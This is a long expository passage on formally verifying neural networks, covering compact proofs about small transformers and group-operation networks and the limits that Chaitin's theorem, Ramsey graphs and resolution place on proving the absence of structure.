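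Training can keep interval bounds tight too, but it restricts the weights and can lower accuracy. For two linear layers, Mao and colleagues prove that the bounds are exact only if all the routes from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If the bounds are exact and no weight is zero, training can freely choose only 1,999 of the million signs in a combined 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. They also compared training methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In a network trained to resist tampering without interval bounds, the true ranges were about 0.1% as wide as the intervals, and accuracy was 81.2%. Training directly on the interval bounds raised the ratio to 80% and lowered accuracy to 63.0%. A milder method reached only 3% but kept 78.2% accuracy, and a stronger verification program could certify more of its answers. So a network can be provable in a small neighbourhood without tight intervals,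 if the prover uses a more precise method.

### Why results about random matrices don't settle the matter

A proof about a particular network can't assume the true worst case of 7.5 for random layers. That figure holds for nearly all randomly drawn matrices, but the network's weights are fixed and might be among the exceptions.

It also isn't enough for the weights to look random. A random layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs might have weights that are typically about 0.03 in size. If we shift each weight up or down by 0.01, choosing the signs so that the changes reinforce each other along one input direction, the overall spread of the weights grows by only about 5%, and no single weight looks unusual. But the layer now stretches that direction about tenfold instead of at most twofold.

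For a single layer, this isn't a serious obstacle, because a computer can quickly find the largest stretch of a matrix, which would reveal the hidden direction. The restricted isometry property, which engineers use to reconstruct signals from few measurements, is much harder to check. A matrix has this property if it approximately preserves the length of every vector with only a few nonzero entries. Suitable random matrices have it with high probability, but *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) points out that deciding whether a given matrix has it is NP-hard. According to *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (2020), the problem remains NP-hard even when the matrix is guaranteed either to have the property or to be far from having it. For vectors with 1,000 entries, of which ten may be nonzero, checking every set of positions one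 by one would mean checking about 10²³ sets.

Trained weights are also not random draws, and training can create the alignment that the random calculation excludes. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied linear networks that learn to separate two classes of points which a flat boundary can divide. As training continues, each layer comes closer to acting on a single direction, and its output direction lines up with the strongest input direction of the next layer, so the layers' worst cases combine. In 20 fully aligned layers that each stretch by 2, the true worst case is about a million, which matches the multiplied bound and is about 140,000 times the figure of 7.5. Their theorem covers only linear networks on data of this kind, but in a preliminary experiment they found a form of the same alignment in AlexNet.

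A trained network probably contains both strong directions that training has lined up and a remainder that acts more or less at random. Interpretability can help identify the strong directions, which the prover can then treat exactly. The prover still has to show that the remainder's worst directions don't line up. Without a short argument for that, the prover must either multiply everything out or accept a bound far above the true error, as Gross and colleagues found even in their small transformer.

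## What happened when researchers proved things about a small transformer?

Gross and colleagues encountered these problems in a single-layer transformer. They trained 151 copies, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They then wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on every copy. The copies are right on 99.92% of inputs on average. A brute-force proof can confirm this accuracy, so the researchers could compare it with the bounds from proofs that needed less computation. The best of those proofs guaranteed about 95%, and the ones that took the most shortcuts guaranteed 28% or less.

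### How the transformer finds the largest number

The model has no ReLUs and only one attention head, the component of a transformer that moves information between positions. Given the input 40, 62, 3, 0, the head scores each of the four numbers and turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. It then uses those shares to take a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. This average, plus a small direct contribution from the last number, determines a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

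Training produced a simple method. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In the example, nearly all the attention goes to 62. The head then copies what it attends to, so 62 adds more to the answer "62" than to any other. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers and the direct contribution hardly matter.

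The evidence for this account is strong. The attention scores form a 64 by 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. Any such table can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces. Here the strongest piece, which encodes the size of the attended number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Most interpretability researchers would stop here and call the rest noise.

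### From 16.8 million cases to 65,536

The general reasoning in each proof holds for any weights, so a program written once could produce a bound for all 151 copies.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16,777,216 inputs. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes 2⁴⁷ operations, but a direct count of the arithmetic gives about 65,000 operations per run, which suggests a total nearer 2⁴⁰. Either total is feasible for a computer, and Jason Gross, who led the project, told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) that the computation takes about a minute.

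The next proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which here is 64 numbers. According to Gross, it needs only one insight, that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and it counts everything else as error. For example, in the input 10, 35, 62, 20, the 10 and the 35 affect the scores separately because the head computes a weighted average, and one of them favours a given wrong answer at least as much as the other. If the model fails on this input, it must also fail when the more harmful of the two fills both places. So if the model succeeds both with 10 in both places and with 35 in both places, the prover can count the original input as correct without running the model on it.

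This leaves inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof also assumes the worst order, so it doesn't have to check each order separately. *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, 2024) counts 1,048,576 remaining cases. The proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%. Brute force would cover only about 500 inputs with the same number of operations.

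The proof's advantage over brute force grows quickly with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, including some that pick the largest of 20 numbers. Those have about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and the researchers estimate that checking them by brute force would take 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy for these models in under two minutes. It guaranteed 94.1% for five numbers and 91.4% for ten. The result for 20 numbers is the paper's most encouraging evidence that understanding a model can replace brute force.

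A sub-cubic proof cannot check every combination of three numbers. It considers two at a time, which gives about 65,536 cases, so it has to use more information about the model. The exact value of a smaller number matters only if it is close to the largest. When the head attends only to the largest number, the right answer usually leads by at least 7 points. With equal attention, a smaller number could give a wrong answer an advantage of about 43 points. A number one below the largest gets about a third of the attention, which reduces that advantage to around 13 points, still enough to overturn the lead. For a number three below, the advantage is about 1.1 points, and for a number four below, about 0.3. The proof can therefore group all the sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group.

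The proof also has to bound other quantities separately even though they depend on the same number, which loses information. Suppose one part of a score is −y and another is y plus a small wobble of at most 0.1 either way, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is never below −0.1, but bounding the two parts separately gives minimums of −10 and −0.1, or −10.1 in total. The researchers avoid this by moving y, the average of the second part, into the first part, where it cancels exactly. Only the wobble then needs a separate bound. The sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% with this trick and only 34.9% without it.

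The remaining proofs are designed to avoid multiplying matrices. The table gives the full paper's averages over the 151 models. Earlier presentations gave different figures, such as 98.4% for the cubic proof in Gross's talk.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic, all matrices multiplied out | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
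| Attention matrices only partly multiplied | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a shortcut for the direct contribution | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Attention matrices never multiplied | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| The same, with a shortcut for the direct contribution | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

From the third row down, the guarantee falls by more than half while the number of operations barely changes. The matrices are so small that multiplying them takes almost no computation. The shortcuts would matter only in a larger model, and even there they would not reduce the total computation much, because Gross and colleagues found no good way to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. All the sub-cubic proofs still multiply out the matrices in that part. The lower rows are better read as an experiment on how much accuracy a prover loses by using less computation on one component.

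The direct contribution of the last number has a negligible effect on the model's answers. Yet when the researchers bounded its unexplained part using only the largest amount by which that part could stretch a vector, the guarantee dropped to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. A better method for the same component, which took about as much computation, kept the guarantee at 63.3%.

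Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers that must be looked up instead of derived. Brute force requires 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof requires about 16,000, and the shorter ones between 4,000 and 8,000. The shorter proofs therefore rest on more understanding, but their guarantees are weaker because a more compressed description leaves out more of the model. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was usually better for models that matched the description more closely.

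### A leftover of 1.85

The attention scores, which are a product of four matrices, show most clearly how errors build up. The researchers split each matrix into simple pieces and a leftover, and could then compute everything exactly except the product of the four leftovers. The entries of each leftover look like draws from a normal distribution.

The product of the four matrices is a 64 by 64 table of small corrections to the attention scores. The head's attention depends only on the differences between scores in a row, so the corrections matter only through their spread within a row, the largest entry minus the smallest. In the model the researchers examined most closely, this spread is never more than 1.85. On the same scale, the attention score rises by about 7 from one number to the next. The corrections are therefore far too small to make the head give a smaller number more attention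 than a larger one, and anyone who multiplies out the matrices can see this immediately.

Gross and colleagues wanted to establish it without doing so. These are the bounds they got for that model:

| Method | Bound on the spread |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and measure the spread | 1.85 |
| Multiply all four and double the largest entry | about 2 |
| Multiply them into two groups, then bound how the groups combine | 5.67 |
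| Find the largest stretch of the whole product | 10.7 |
| Find the largest stretch of each matrix and multiply the four results | 43 |
| Bound the spread one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The figure of 97 comes from a rule for the product of two matrices A and B. The spread in a row of AB is at most the sum of the spreads in B's rows, each multiplied by the absolute value of the matching entry of A. Like interval arithmetic, the rule ignores the signs in A. Applying it repeatedly lets the prover avoid multiplying any of the matrices, but loosens the bound at every step.

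The last row uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. The norms of the four leftovers are about 10, 4, 4 and 10, which leads to the bound of 2,732. The norm of their product is only about 12, which would give a bound of 17. Multiplying the matrices before taking the norm, instead of after, would thus make the bound about 160 times smaller.

A spread of 5.67 is less than the 7 points between neighbouring numbers, and using this bound lowers the guarantee only slightly, from 70.2% to 67.5% on average. A spread of 97 covers about 14 steps between neighbouring numbers, so the prover has to allow for the head attending more to 48 than to 62, and the guarantee drops to 31.6%. A spread of 2,732 is about six times the whole difference in attention between 0 and 63, so it gives no information about which number the head attends to.

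Filan objected that multiplying the matrices takes little computation compared with checking every input. Gross agreed that this is true even for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000. If such a model were 10,000 numbers wide, the largest multiplication would take about 25 trillion steps, which is little work for a modern AI chip. But non-linear steps between the matrices, such as ReLUs, would make it impossible to multiply them together. The ban on multiplying is an artificial rule in this model, meant to imitate that obstacle in larger ones.

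I think the experiment therefore shows fairly well how quickly errors can compound, but it is weaker evidence that they must. Someone proving a bound for this particular model has no reason to accept 97. Gross and colleagues only speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up across layers.

### Was the leftover really noise?

If the leftover had no structure, random numbers of the same size should behave the same way. To test this, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values and measured the spread of the product. Over 100 trials, the spread averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The spread for the real matrices was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, which would almost never happen by chance.

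So the leftover did contain a pattern. Its entries tend to be larger for larger numbers. The researchers suggest that errors for larger numbers do less harm, so training does less to remove them. When the largest of four random numbers is high, it is more likely to be well ahead of the second largest. The pattern is harmless here. But even in this transformer, one of the simplest anyone could train, someone who assumed that the leftover was random would have underestimated its spread by about 30%.

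One of the researchers also reported very preliminary evidence from other small models, particularly ones that do modular addition. Replacing the supposed noise in these models with random numbers reduced their performance about as steeply as shortening the proofs reduced the guarantees. This suggests that the supposed noise was often doing something useful that nobody had understood. On this evidence, only a narrow range of explanations leaves a remainder that is truly structureless but would take too much computation to bound.

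This matters for ARC's argument because better interpretability could rescue many proofs if most fail because the explanation is incomplete, but it won't help if they fail because real noise is hard to bound. The gap between 1.85 and 97 comes mostly from the difficulty of bounding noise, since even purely random leftovers would have a small true spread and a large bound. Two later studies give an example of each kind of failure.

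### Permutations: a proof that exposes a wrong explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each network takes two rearrangements of five objects and outputs the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed.

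Their proof starts with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that running it once gives the right answer's lead over every other answer for all 14,400 inputs. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. On any input where the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

The researchers trained 100 networks, all of which were 100% accurate. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. The guarantees averaged only 50.4%, because about half were near 100% and most of the rest were 0%.

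Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not work as the explanation described. For example, some lacked neurons that it required. Among the 55 networks that did not visibly depart from the explanation, the average guarantee was 91.7%. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations, which describes groups of inputs that each neuron treats alike, gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

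Ordinary tests had not exposed the problem. The team behind that earlier explanation had checked it by intervening on parts of the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results again appeared to support it. The proofs were a stricter test and therefore more informative. But Wu and colleagues don't treat a guarantee of 0% as strong evidence against an explanation, because the prover may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the explanation into a bound.

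This proof saves a modest amount of time over brute force, but the saving would grow with the size of the problem. Brute force takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the proof takes time proportional to the square. Both still have to consider every pair of inputs in some way, which is infeasible for language.

### Clock addition: a good explanation with a loose bound

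In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a layer of 512 ReLU neurons in a transformer that adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The model adds all 3,481 pairs correctly. Earlier work had shown that such a model places each number at an angle on a circle and that its neurons somehow double the angle, but researchers had established the doubling only by running the layer on every input.

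Yip and colleagues worked out how the layer doubles the angle. Certain integrals, or areas under a curve, exactly equal the doubled angle. A standard way to estimate an area is to fill it with thin rectangles and add up their areas. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the weights set its width and position. The model does this at four frequencies, or speeds of going round the circle.

Running all the inputs shows that the estimate's error is only 3% to 5% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also bounded the error without running the inputs. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle, and they added up these limits. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons, because the same limit holds for every input.

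The resulting bounds were between 48% and 70%, or 11 to 16 times the true error. They are very loose but not vacuous, since an error of 100% would mean that the explanation accounted for nothing. They are loose because the proof adds the rectangles' errors as if they all went in the same direction, when one rectangle is often too high where its neighbour is too low, and the errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues could see the cancellation but found no computationally efficient way to calculate it.

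These figures concern only one component. The researchers split ReLU into a linear part, which they could handle exactly, and an absolute value, to which the bounds apply. They did not derive a guarantee of the whole model's accuracy. The method also worked on other copies of the model. Of 151 copies, 100 had neurons that clearly fitted the pattern. In those, the true error was below 10% for 295 of the 358 combinations of model and frequency. The median bound for these was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

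So the permutation networks mostly failed where the explanation was wrong, while the bound for clock addition was loose even though the explanation was right. A mathematician might say that Yip and colleagues still hadn't explained why the rectangles are so well placed. Gross takes this view, and says that whenever a proof was hard to shorten, the researchers turned out not to have understood something about the model. If the placement has a short explanation, someone may find it and tighten the bound, but if the 512 numbers just happen to be well arranged, there may be no shorter way to do this than adding them up.

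### What this says about large models

Proofs about small transformers can avoid both brute force and trivial bounds. A proof can cover 10³⁶ inputs in two minutes and still guarantee most of a model's accuracy. But an accurate explanation isn't enough to keep a bound tight. We can't tell from either finding how quickly the guarantees would weaken in a model with a hundred layers.

These models are easier to prove things about than a chatbot because each task has an exact right answer, the vocabulary is tiny, and there is only one layer. The argument that reduces 16.8 million inputs to about a million cases depends on the model having one attention head whose output goes straight to the answer. In a presentation of their results, Gross and colleagues list several open problems for larger models, including the compounding errors and an exponential growth with the number of layers.

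Some of the work does transfer between tasks. Gross says the fiddly techniques for bounding the difference between two sets of matrices, developed for the largest-number task, were exactly the same in the studies of permutations and clock addition. But researchers had to find a new explanation each time and write the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck for larger models.

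One idea for removing the bottleneck is to use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers at once in terms of a few features. Gross explained the plan to Filan in March 2025. The prover would start by assuming that the crosscoder's description is perfect, then bound how far it is from the real model. If the features never affected one another, the prover could run each feature through the model once, instead of each text. But they do, so the prover must also check pairs of features, and the computation required becomes the square of the number of features times that of one run.

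Gross expected the bounds from this method to be "almost certainly" vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as texts, because small errors would still grow through the layers. The project therefore set aside the full proof and used the size of the interactions to find where the crosscoder's description was incomplete. In June 2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* still described a formal compact proof as yet to be built.

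Gross said that the work on compact proofs began as an attempt to get guarantees and became a way to measure explanations, because "it's very hard to get proofs about things". *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also recommends compact proofs as a promising way to judge interpretability research. A proof can be useful for that purpose even if its bound is too weak to make anyone safer, as long as a better explanation gives a better bound.

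For language models, Gross thinks a prover could safely use very simple facts, such as that a model nearly always treats two capitalisations of a word alike. Merging such cases would shorten a brute-force proof a little. Gross expects that most explanations more complicated than this would "completely destroy the bound", but said in the same interview that nothing so far looked like a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and suggested changing the networks to make their noise easier to bound. In the 2024 paper, Gross and colleagues had proposed replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case, the approach ARC favours.

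Other researchers have proved weaker statements about larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about the internal mechanisms of pretrained transformers, such as which earlier word an attention head attends to. Its method can prove that a mechanism observed on one input persists under every small change to that input, within a stated limit. Unlike the compact proofs, the result applies to real language models, but each proof covers only one input and small changes to it.

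## Why is a lack of structure harder to prove than its presence?

Gross and colleagues found that the entries in the leftover part of their transformer tend to be larger for larger numbers. Anyone can check this pattern by looking at the entries. If the researchers had found no pattern, they would have had no comparable evidence that none existed, because there could still have been one that nobody thought to look for.

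ARC thinks the difficulty of proving a lack of structure extends well beyond neural networks. Showing one pattern is enough to prove that something has structure, but proving that it has none requires an argument that rules out every pattern it could have had.

Structure is easier to prove than its absence because a pattern is easier to check once someone has found it, though finding it can be extremely hard. Some absences are also easy to prove. For example, a computer can show that a list of a million numbers has no duplicates by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. This works because a duplicate is one narrow kind of pattern, and sorting exposes every instance of it. "No structure of any kind" is a much broader claim, and it needs a definition before anyone can try to prove it.

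### What "no structure" could mean

By the weakest definition, a string of a million bits (zeros and ones) lacks structure if it passes a fixed list of statistical tests. For example, about half of its bits should be ones, and each of the eight possible blocks of three bits should occur about equally often. This is easy to prove by running the tests, but it only excludes the patterns those tests detect. The first million binary digits of π pass the usual tests, although a short program can print them. Similarly, a layer of a network can stretch one hidden direction tenfold without any single weight looking unusual.

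A stronger definition, pseudorandomness, replaces the list with a whole class of observers, such as all programs that finish in a reasonable time. It applies to a rule for producing strings and not to a single string. Suppose that a generator turns a random seed of 128 bits into a million bits. An observer A reads a string and answers 1 or 0. The generator is pseudorandom to a class of observers if

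|Pr[A(generated string) = 1] − Pr[A(random string) = 1]|

is negligible for every A in the class. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds and recognise the generator's output, so the choice of class matters. The primer *Pseudorandom Generators* relates the idea to Leibniz's principle that things nobody can tell apart are identical. Mathematicians can prove that some generators fool observers with very little memory. For observers as powerful as ordinary computers, cryptographers rely on unproved assumptions.

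The strictest definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(w), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string w and then stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. The generator's output has a complexity of at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator's program. A string has no structure in this sense if no program that prints it is noticeably shorter than the string. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long strings, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another.

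Ordinary statistical patterns allow a string to be described in fewer bits. If 51% of the million bits are ones, a program can store the number of ones and then the string's position in a list of all strings with that many ones. This takes about 280 bits less than storing the string directly, not counting the fixed length of the program. But Kolmogorov complexity also reflects regularities that no practical test would find. If the generator is good, no efficient test can distinguish the generated million bits from random ones, yet they have an extremely short description.

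### Counting the strings that have a short description

Nearly all strings lack structure even by this strictest definition. A program is itself a string of bits. To shorten a string of n bits by more than 10 bits, someone needs a program of at most n − 11 bits. The number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than that. Each program prints at most one string, so these programs can print fewer than 1 in 1,024 of the strings. Programs more than 20 bits shorter can print fewer than one in a million.

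If someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results, the complexity of the string is at least 999,990 with a probability of more than 99.9%. Chaitin (1971) showed in *Computational Complexity and Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem* that no amount of work can turn this near-certainty into a proof.

### Chaitin's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check. Suppose the system is consistent, meaning nobody can derive a contradiction in it, and strong enough to follow a finite computation step by step. Then, by Chaitin's theorem, there is a number L such that the system contains no proof of "K(w) > L" for any particular string w.

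The proof of the theorem is short. Consider a program that does the following:

1. Go through all possible texts in order of length, and check whether each is a valid proof in the system.
2. Stop at the first proof of a statement of the form "K(w) > L".
3. Print w.

This program needs a fixed number of bits, c, for the search and the rules of the system, plus about log₂ L bits to write down L. Suppose for illustration that c is 10,000 and L is 10,020. Writing down L takes 14 bits, so the program is 10,014 bits long. If it found a proof and printed w, the complexity of w would be at most 10,014, and the proved statement that it is above 10,020 would be false. So if the system proves only true statements, the program never finds such a proof. Because the program would eventually reach every proof in the system, no such proof exists.

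This argument works only if what the system proves about complexity is true, and Chaitin shows that consistency guarantees this. Suppose the system proved "K(w) > L" and the statement were false. Some program of at most L bits would then print w, and the system could trace that program's run to the end and prove that K(w) is at most L, contradicting its proof that K(w) > L.

Chaitin compares the argument to Berry's paradox, which concerns "the least natural number not nameable in fewer than 10000000 characters". The phrase itself names that number in far fewer characters.

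With these figures, more than 99.9% of all million-bit strings have a complexity of at least 999,990. The system can prove this general result, but it cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 10,020. More time would not help, because no such proof exists at any length. Running all the shorter programs to see what they print doesn't work either, since some of them never stop and there is no general way to tell which.

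The limit depends on how one numbers the possible programs, and *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) showed that for any formal system there is a legitimate numbering that makes the limit zero. This refutes the usual interpretation, which Chaitin later introduced, that the limit measures how much information the axioms contain and that no system can prove a string to be more complex than the system itself. Raatikainen also cites Michiel van Lambalgen's argument that infinitely many theories of increasing strength share the same limit, so stronger axioms do not necessarily raise it. A prover could always add "this string has a complexity above 900,000" as an axiom, but that would assume the conclusion.

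### Hay in a haystack

Mathematicians often know that nearly every object of some kind has a property but cannot produce an example. Quanta Magazine calls this the search for hay in a haystack. The needles are the objects with simple formulas, which are easy to write down but not typical.

Ramsey graphs are the classic example. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines between some of the pairs. A clique is a set of vertices with a line between every pair, and an independent set is a set of vertices with no lines between them. Every large enough graph contains one or the other of a given size. Among any six people, for instance, there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. The question is how many vertices a graph can have without containing either one of size s.

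Quanta Magazine's *After 80 Years, Mathematicians Give Famed ‘Erdős Method’ an Upgrade* (2026) recounts how Paul Erdős answered part of this question in 1947 without drawing a graph. In his argument, a coin toss decides whether to draw a line between each pair of vertices. A given set of s vertices contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that it forms a clique or an independent set is 2 × 2^(−s(s−1)/2). Multiplying this by the number of such sets gives the expected number of cliques and independent sets of size s. For 2²⁰ vertices (about a million) and s = 40, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁴². Practically every graph with that many vertices therefore has no clique or independent set of size 40.

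Proving this for one particular graph can be much harder. A simple search builds cliques one vertex at a time and abandons each one that cannot grow. For a typical graph with a thousand vertices and s = 20, it goes through a few hundred billion small cliques, which is feasible, but for a million vertices and s = 40, the number is more than 10⁴⁷.

The alternative is to design a graph for which there is a proof. Korten (2021) defines an explicit construction as a deterministic algorithm that outputs an object whose existence was previously known only from an indirect argument. The algorithm has to be efficient, because otherwise "the first graph in alphabetical order with no clique or independent set of size 40" would count, even though finding that graph could take longer than the age of the universe. *Two-Source Dispersers for Polylogarithmic Entropy and Improved Ramsey Graphs* (2015) uses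 a strict standard called strong explicitness, which requires that a computer can quickly decide from the labels of any two vertices whether a line joins them, without writing out the whole graph.

Erdős offered $100 for an explicit construction in which the number of vertices grows exponentially with s, as it does for random graphs. *An improved algebraic construction for Ramsey numbers* (Ihringer and Mattheus, 2026) reports that no such construction was known in August 2026. The table compares the main results, omitting lower-order factors. Logarithms are base 2.

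| Construction | Vertices without a clique or independent set of size s |
|---|---|
| Erdős, random | 2^(s/2) |
| Frankl and Wilson, explicit | s^(¼ log s / log log s) |
| Ihringer and Mattheus, explicit | s^(log s / log log s) |
| Li, explicit | 2^(s^ε), for some constant ε above 0 |

The best known explicit Ramsey graphs come from the two-source extractors in *Two Source Extractors for Asymptotically Optimal Entropy, and (Many) More* (Li, 2023). A two-source extractor is a function that combines two independent, unreliable sources of randomness into nearly fair bits. It defines a graph whose vertices are the possible input strings, with two strings connected when the output is 1. If the graph had a large clique, drawing both inputs from it would almost always give 1, so the function wouldn't be a good extractor. *Asymptotically Optimal Two Source Extractors for Arbitrary Constant Entropy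 Rate* (Li, 2026) confirms in November 2026 that the 2023 graphs are still the best known explicit ones.

For a graph with N vertices, Li's result excludes cliques and independent sets of size (log N)ᶜ, where c is some constant. Random graphs exclude them at size 2 log N, which is 40 for a million vertices. If c were 10, Li's explicit bound for a million vertices would be 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. That is far more than the number of vertices, and the bound would exclude nothing until the graph had about 2⁵⁹ vertices.

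"It’s very hard to create something that has no structure," Paul Horn of the University of Denver told Quanta Magazine. The explicit graphs in fact have a great deal of structure, and their proofs depend on it. Ihringer and Mattheus take the points of a finite geometry as vertices. One of their graphs has about 10¹⁵ vertices, no clique of more than 16 and no independent set of more than about 60 million. To prove the limit on independent sets, they use a table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each vertex. The rows and columns of any independent set form a triangular block with ones on its diagonal. The rank of such a block equals the number of vertices in the set, so the set can't be larger than the rank of the whole table, which a known formula gives as 6¹⁰ + 1. This excludes every larger independent set at once, without examining any of them. A random graph offers no such formula.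 (ChatGPT 5.6 proposed the first version of this construction.)

Progress has been faster when cliques are limited to a fixed size s and independent sets to a much larger size t. In 2026 Domagoj Bradač proved that such graphs can have roughly tˢ⁻¹ vertices, close to the known maximum, and an OpenAI model soon removed most of the remaining uncertainty. But his proof still selects part of the graph at random. "In an ideal world I would just tell you, look, here’s a graph," Bradač told Macdonald (2026) in *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*.

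Explicit constructions fall well short of this, although the gap is narrowing. For s = 4, Bradač's graphs have about t³ vertices, while an explicit construction by Han, Ihringer and Van Maldeghem has about t^(5/3). In August 2026 Ihringer and Mattheus asked whether an explicit construction's exponent could grow even as fast as a small power of s. By October, *Polynomial families of incident flags and explicit off-diagonal Ramsey graphs* (2026) had given a construction with an exponent of about s/(2 log s) for t much larger than s.

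Some unstructured objects are much easier to identify than others. A Ramanujan graph is an exceptionally well-connected network with the same number of lines at every vertex. A computer can check this property quickly by calculating the graph's eigenvalues, numbers that describe how things spread from vertex to vertex. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that an internal OpenAI model found, includes a deterministic construction of such graphs for every fixed number of lines per vertex. Santhanam notes in *The Complexity of Explicit Constructions* that if a quick test exists for a property that most objects have, a good pseudorandom generator can help to find an explicit example. Nobody knows a quick test for the absence of large cliques and independent sets.

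### How long must the proof be?

If a finite graph has no large clique, brute force can always prove it, whereas the lack of structure in Chaitin's strings can't be proved. But even the shortest proof for the graph may be almost as long as the brute-force one.

Lauria, Pudlák and colleagues proved this for a proof system called resolution in *The complexity of proving that a graph is Ramsey* (2013). Resolution's only rule infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". Most SAT solvers, the programs used in practice to solve large logic puzzles, in effect search for resolution proofs. The result covers every graph with n vertices and no clique or independent set of size c log n, where c is a constant. Any resolution proof that such a graph has this property has a length of at least n raised to a constant multiple of log n. A brute-force proof has a length of the same form. Even if an efficient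 method for constructing these graphs were found, there would be no short resolution proof that it had worked.

The argument uses a game. An Adversary pretends to know a large clique, and a Prover asks about the labels of its vertices one bit at a time. The Prover can forget answers to save memory, and wins by catching the Adversary naming two vertices with no line between them. In a random graph, any small set of vertices has many common neighbours, so the Adversary can always find another vertex that fits everything the Prover remembers. A short resolution proof would give the Prover a way to win with little memory, so no short proof exists. The same idea works for all the graphs in the theorem, because each contains a large part that statistically resembles a random graph.

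This is the closest parallel in pure mathematics to ARC's problem, but resolution is a weak proof system, poorly suited to algebra such as the rank argument, and stronger systems might allow much shorter proofs. The theorem also depends on an encoding that labels the vertices with binary strings. For another natural encoding, Lauria and colleagues could prove it only for proofs that never reuse an intermediate result. *Clique Is Hard on Average for Regular Resolution* (2020) proves a similar limit for random graphs in a restricted form of resolution and leaves the general case open.

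### Which patterns a network proof has to exclude

Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out proving guarantees about a network's accuracy. If there are finitely many inputs, checking them all can prove any true lower bound on accuracy, and the only question is how long the shortest proof is. Lower bounds on a string's complexity would also be provable if every program had a time limit. A prover could then run all the shorter programs, but for a typical million-bit string there would be about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰ of them. For large networks, the length of the shortest proof matters more than whether a proof exists. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, Chaitin's 1974 paper, examines how far extra assumptions can shorten proofs.

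Chaitin's theorem also concerns every computable pattern, whereas a proof about a network only has to exclude those that would change the behaviour in question. Proving that the pattern in the transformer's leftover was harmless, for example, did not require showing that the leftover was random. Requiring proof that the unexplained part of a network has no structure would therefore be stricter than necessary.

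There can still be far too many harmful patterns to check one by one. In the earlier example of a neuron with a thousand inputs, any 100 of the 500 negative connections could cancel the early curve detector, and there are about 10¹⁰⁷ ways to choose them. A practical proof needs a quantity that limits all the harmful combinations together, as the rank does for independent sets and the eigenvalues do for Ramanujan graphs. For deep networks with ReLUs, quantities that are quick to calculate, such as the product of the layers' largest stretches, usually give bounds that are much too loose. Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out a better quantity. But Ihringer and Mattheus could choose a graph whose rank was already known, whereas someone verifying a trained network has to work with whatever weights training produced.

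## Can mathematicians prove that numbers behave as if at random?

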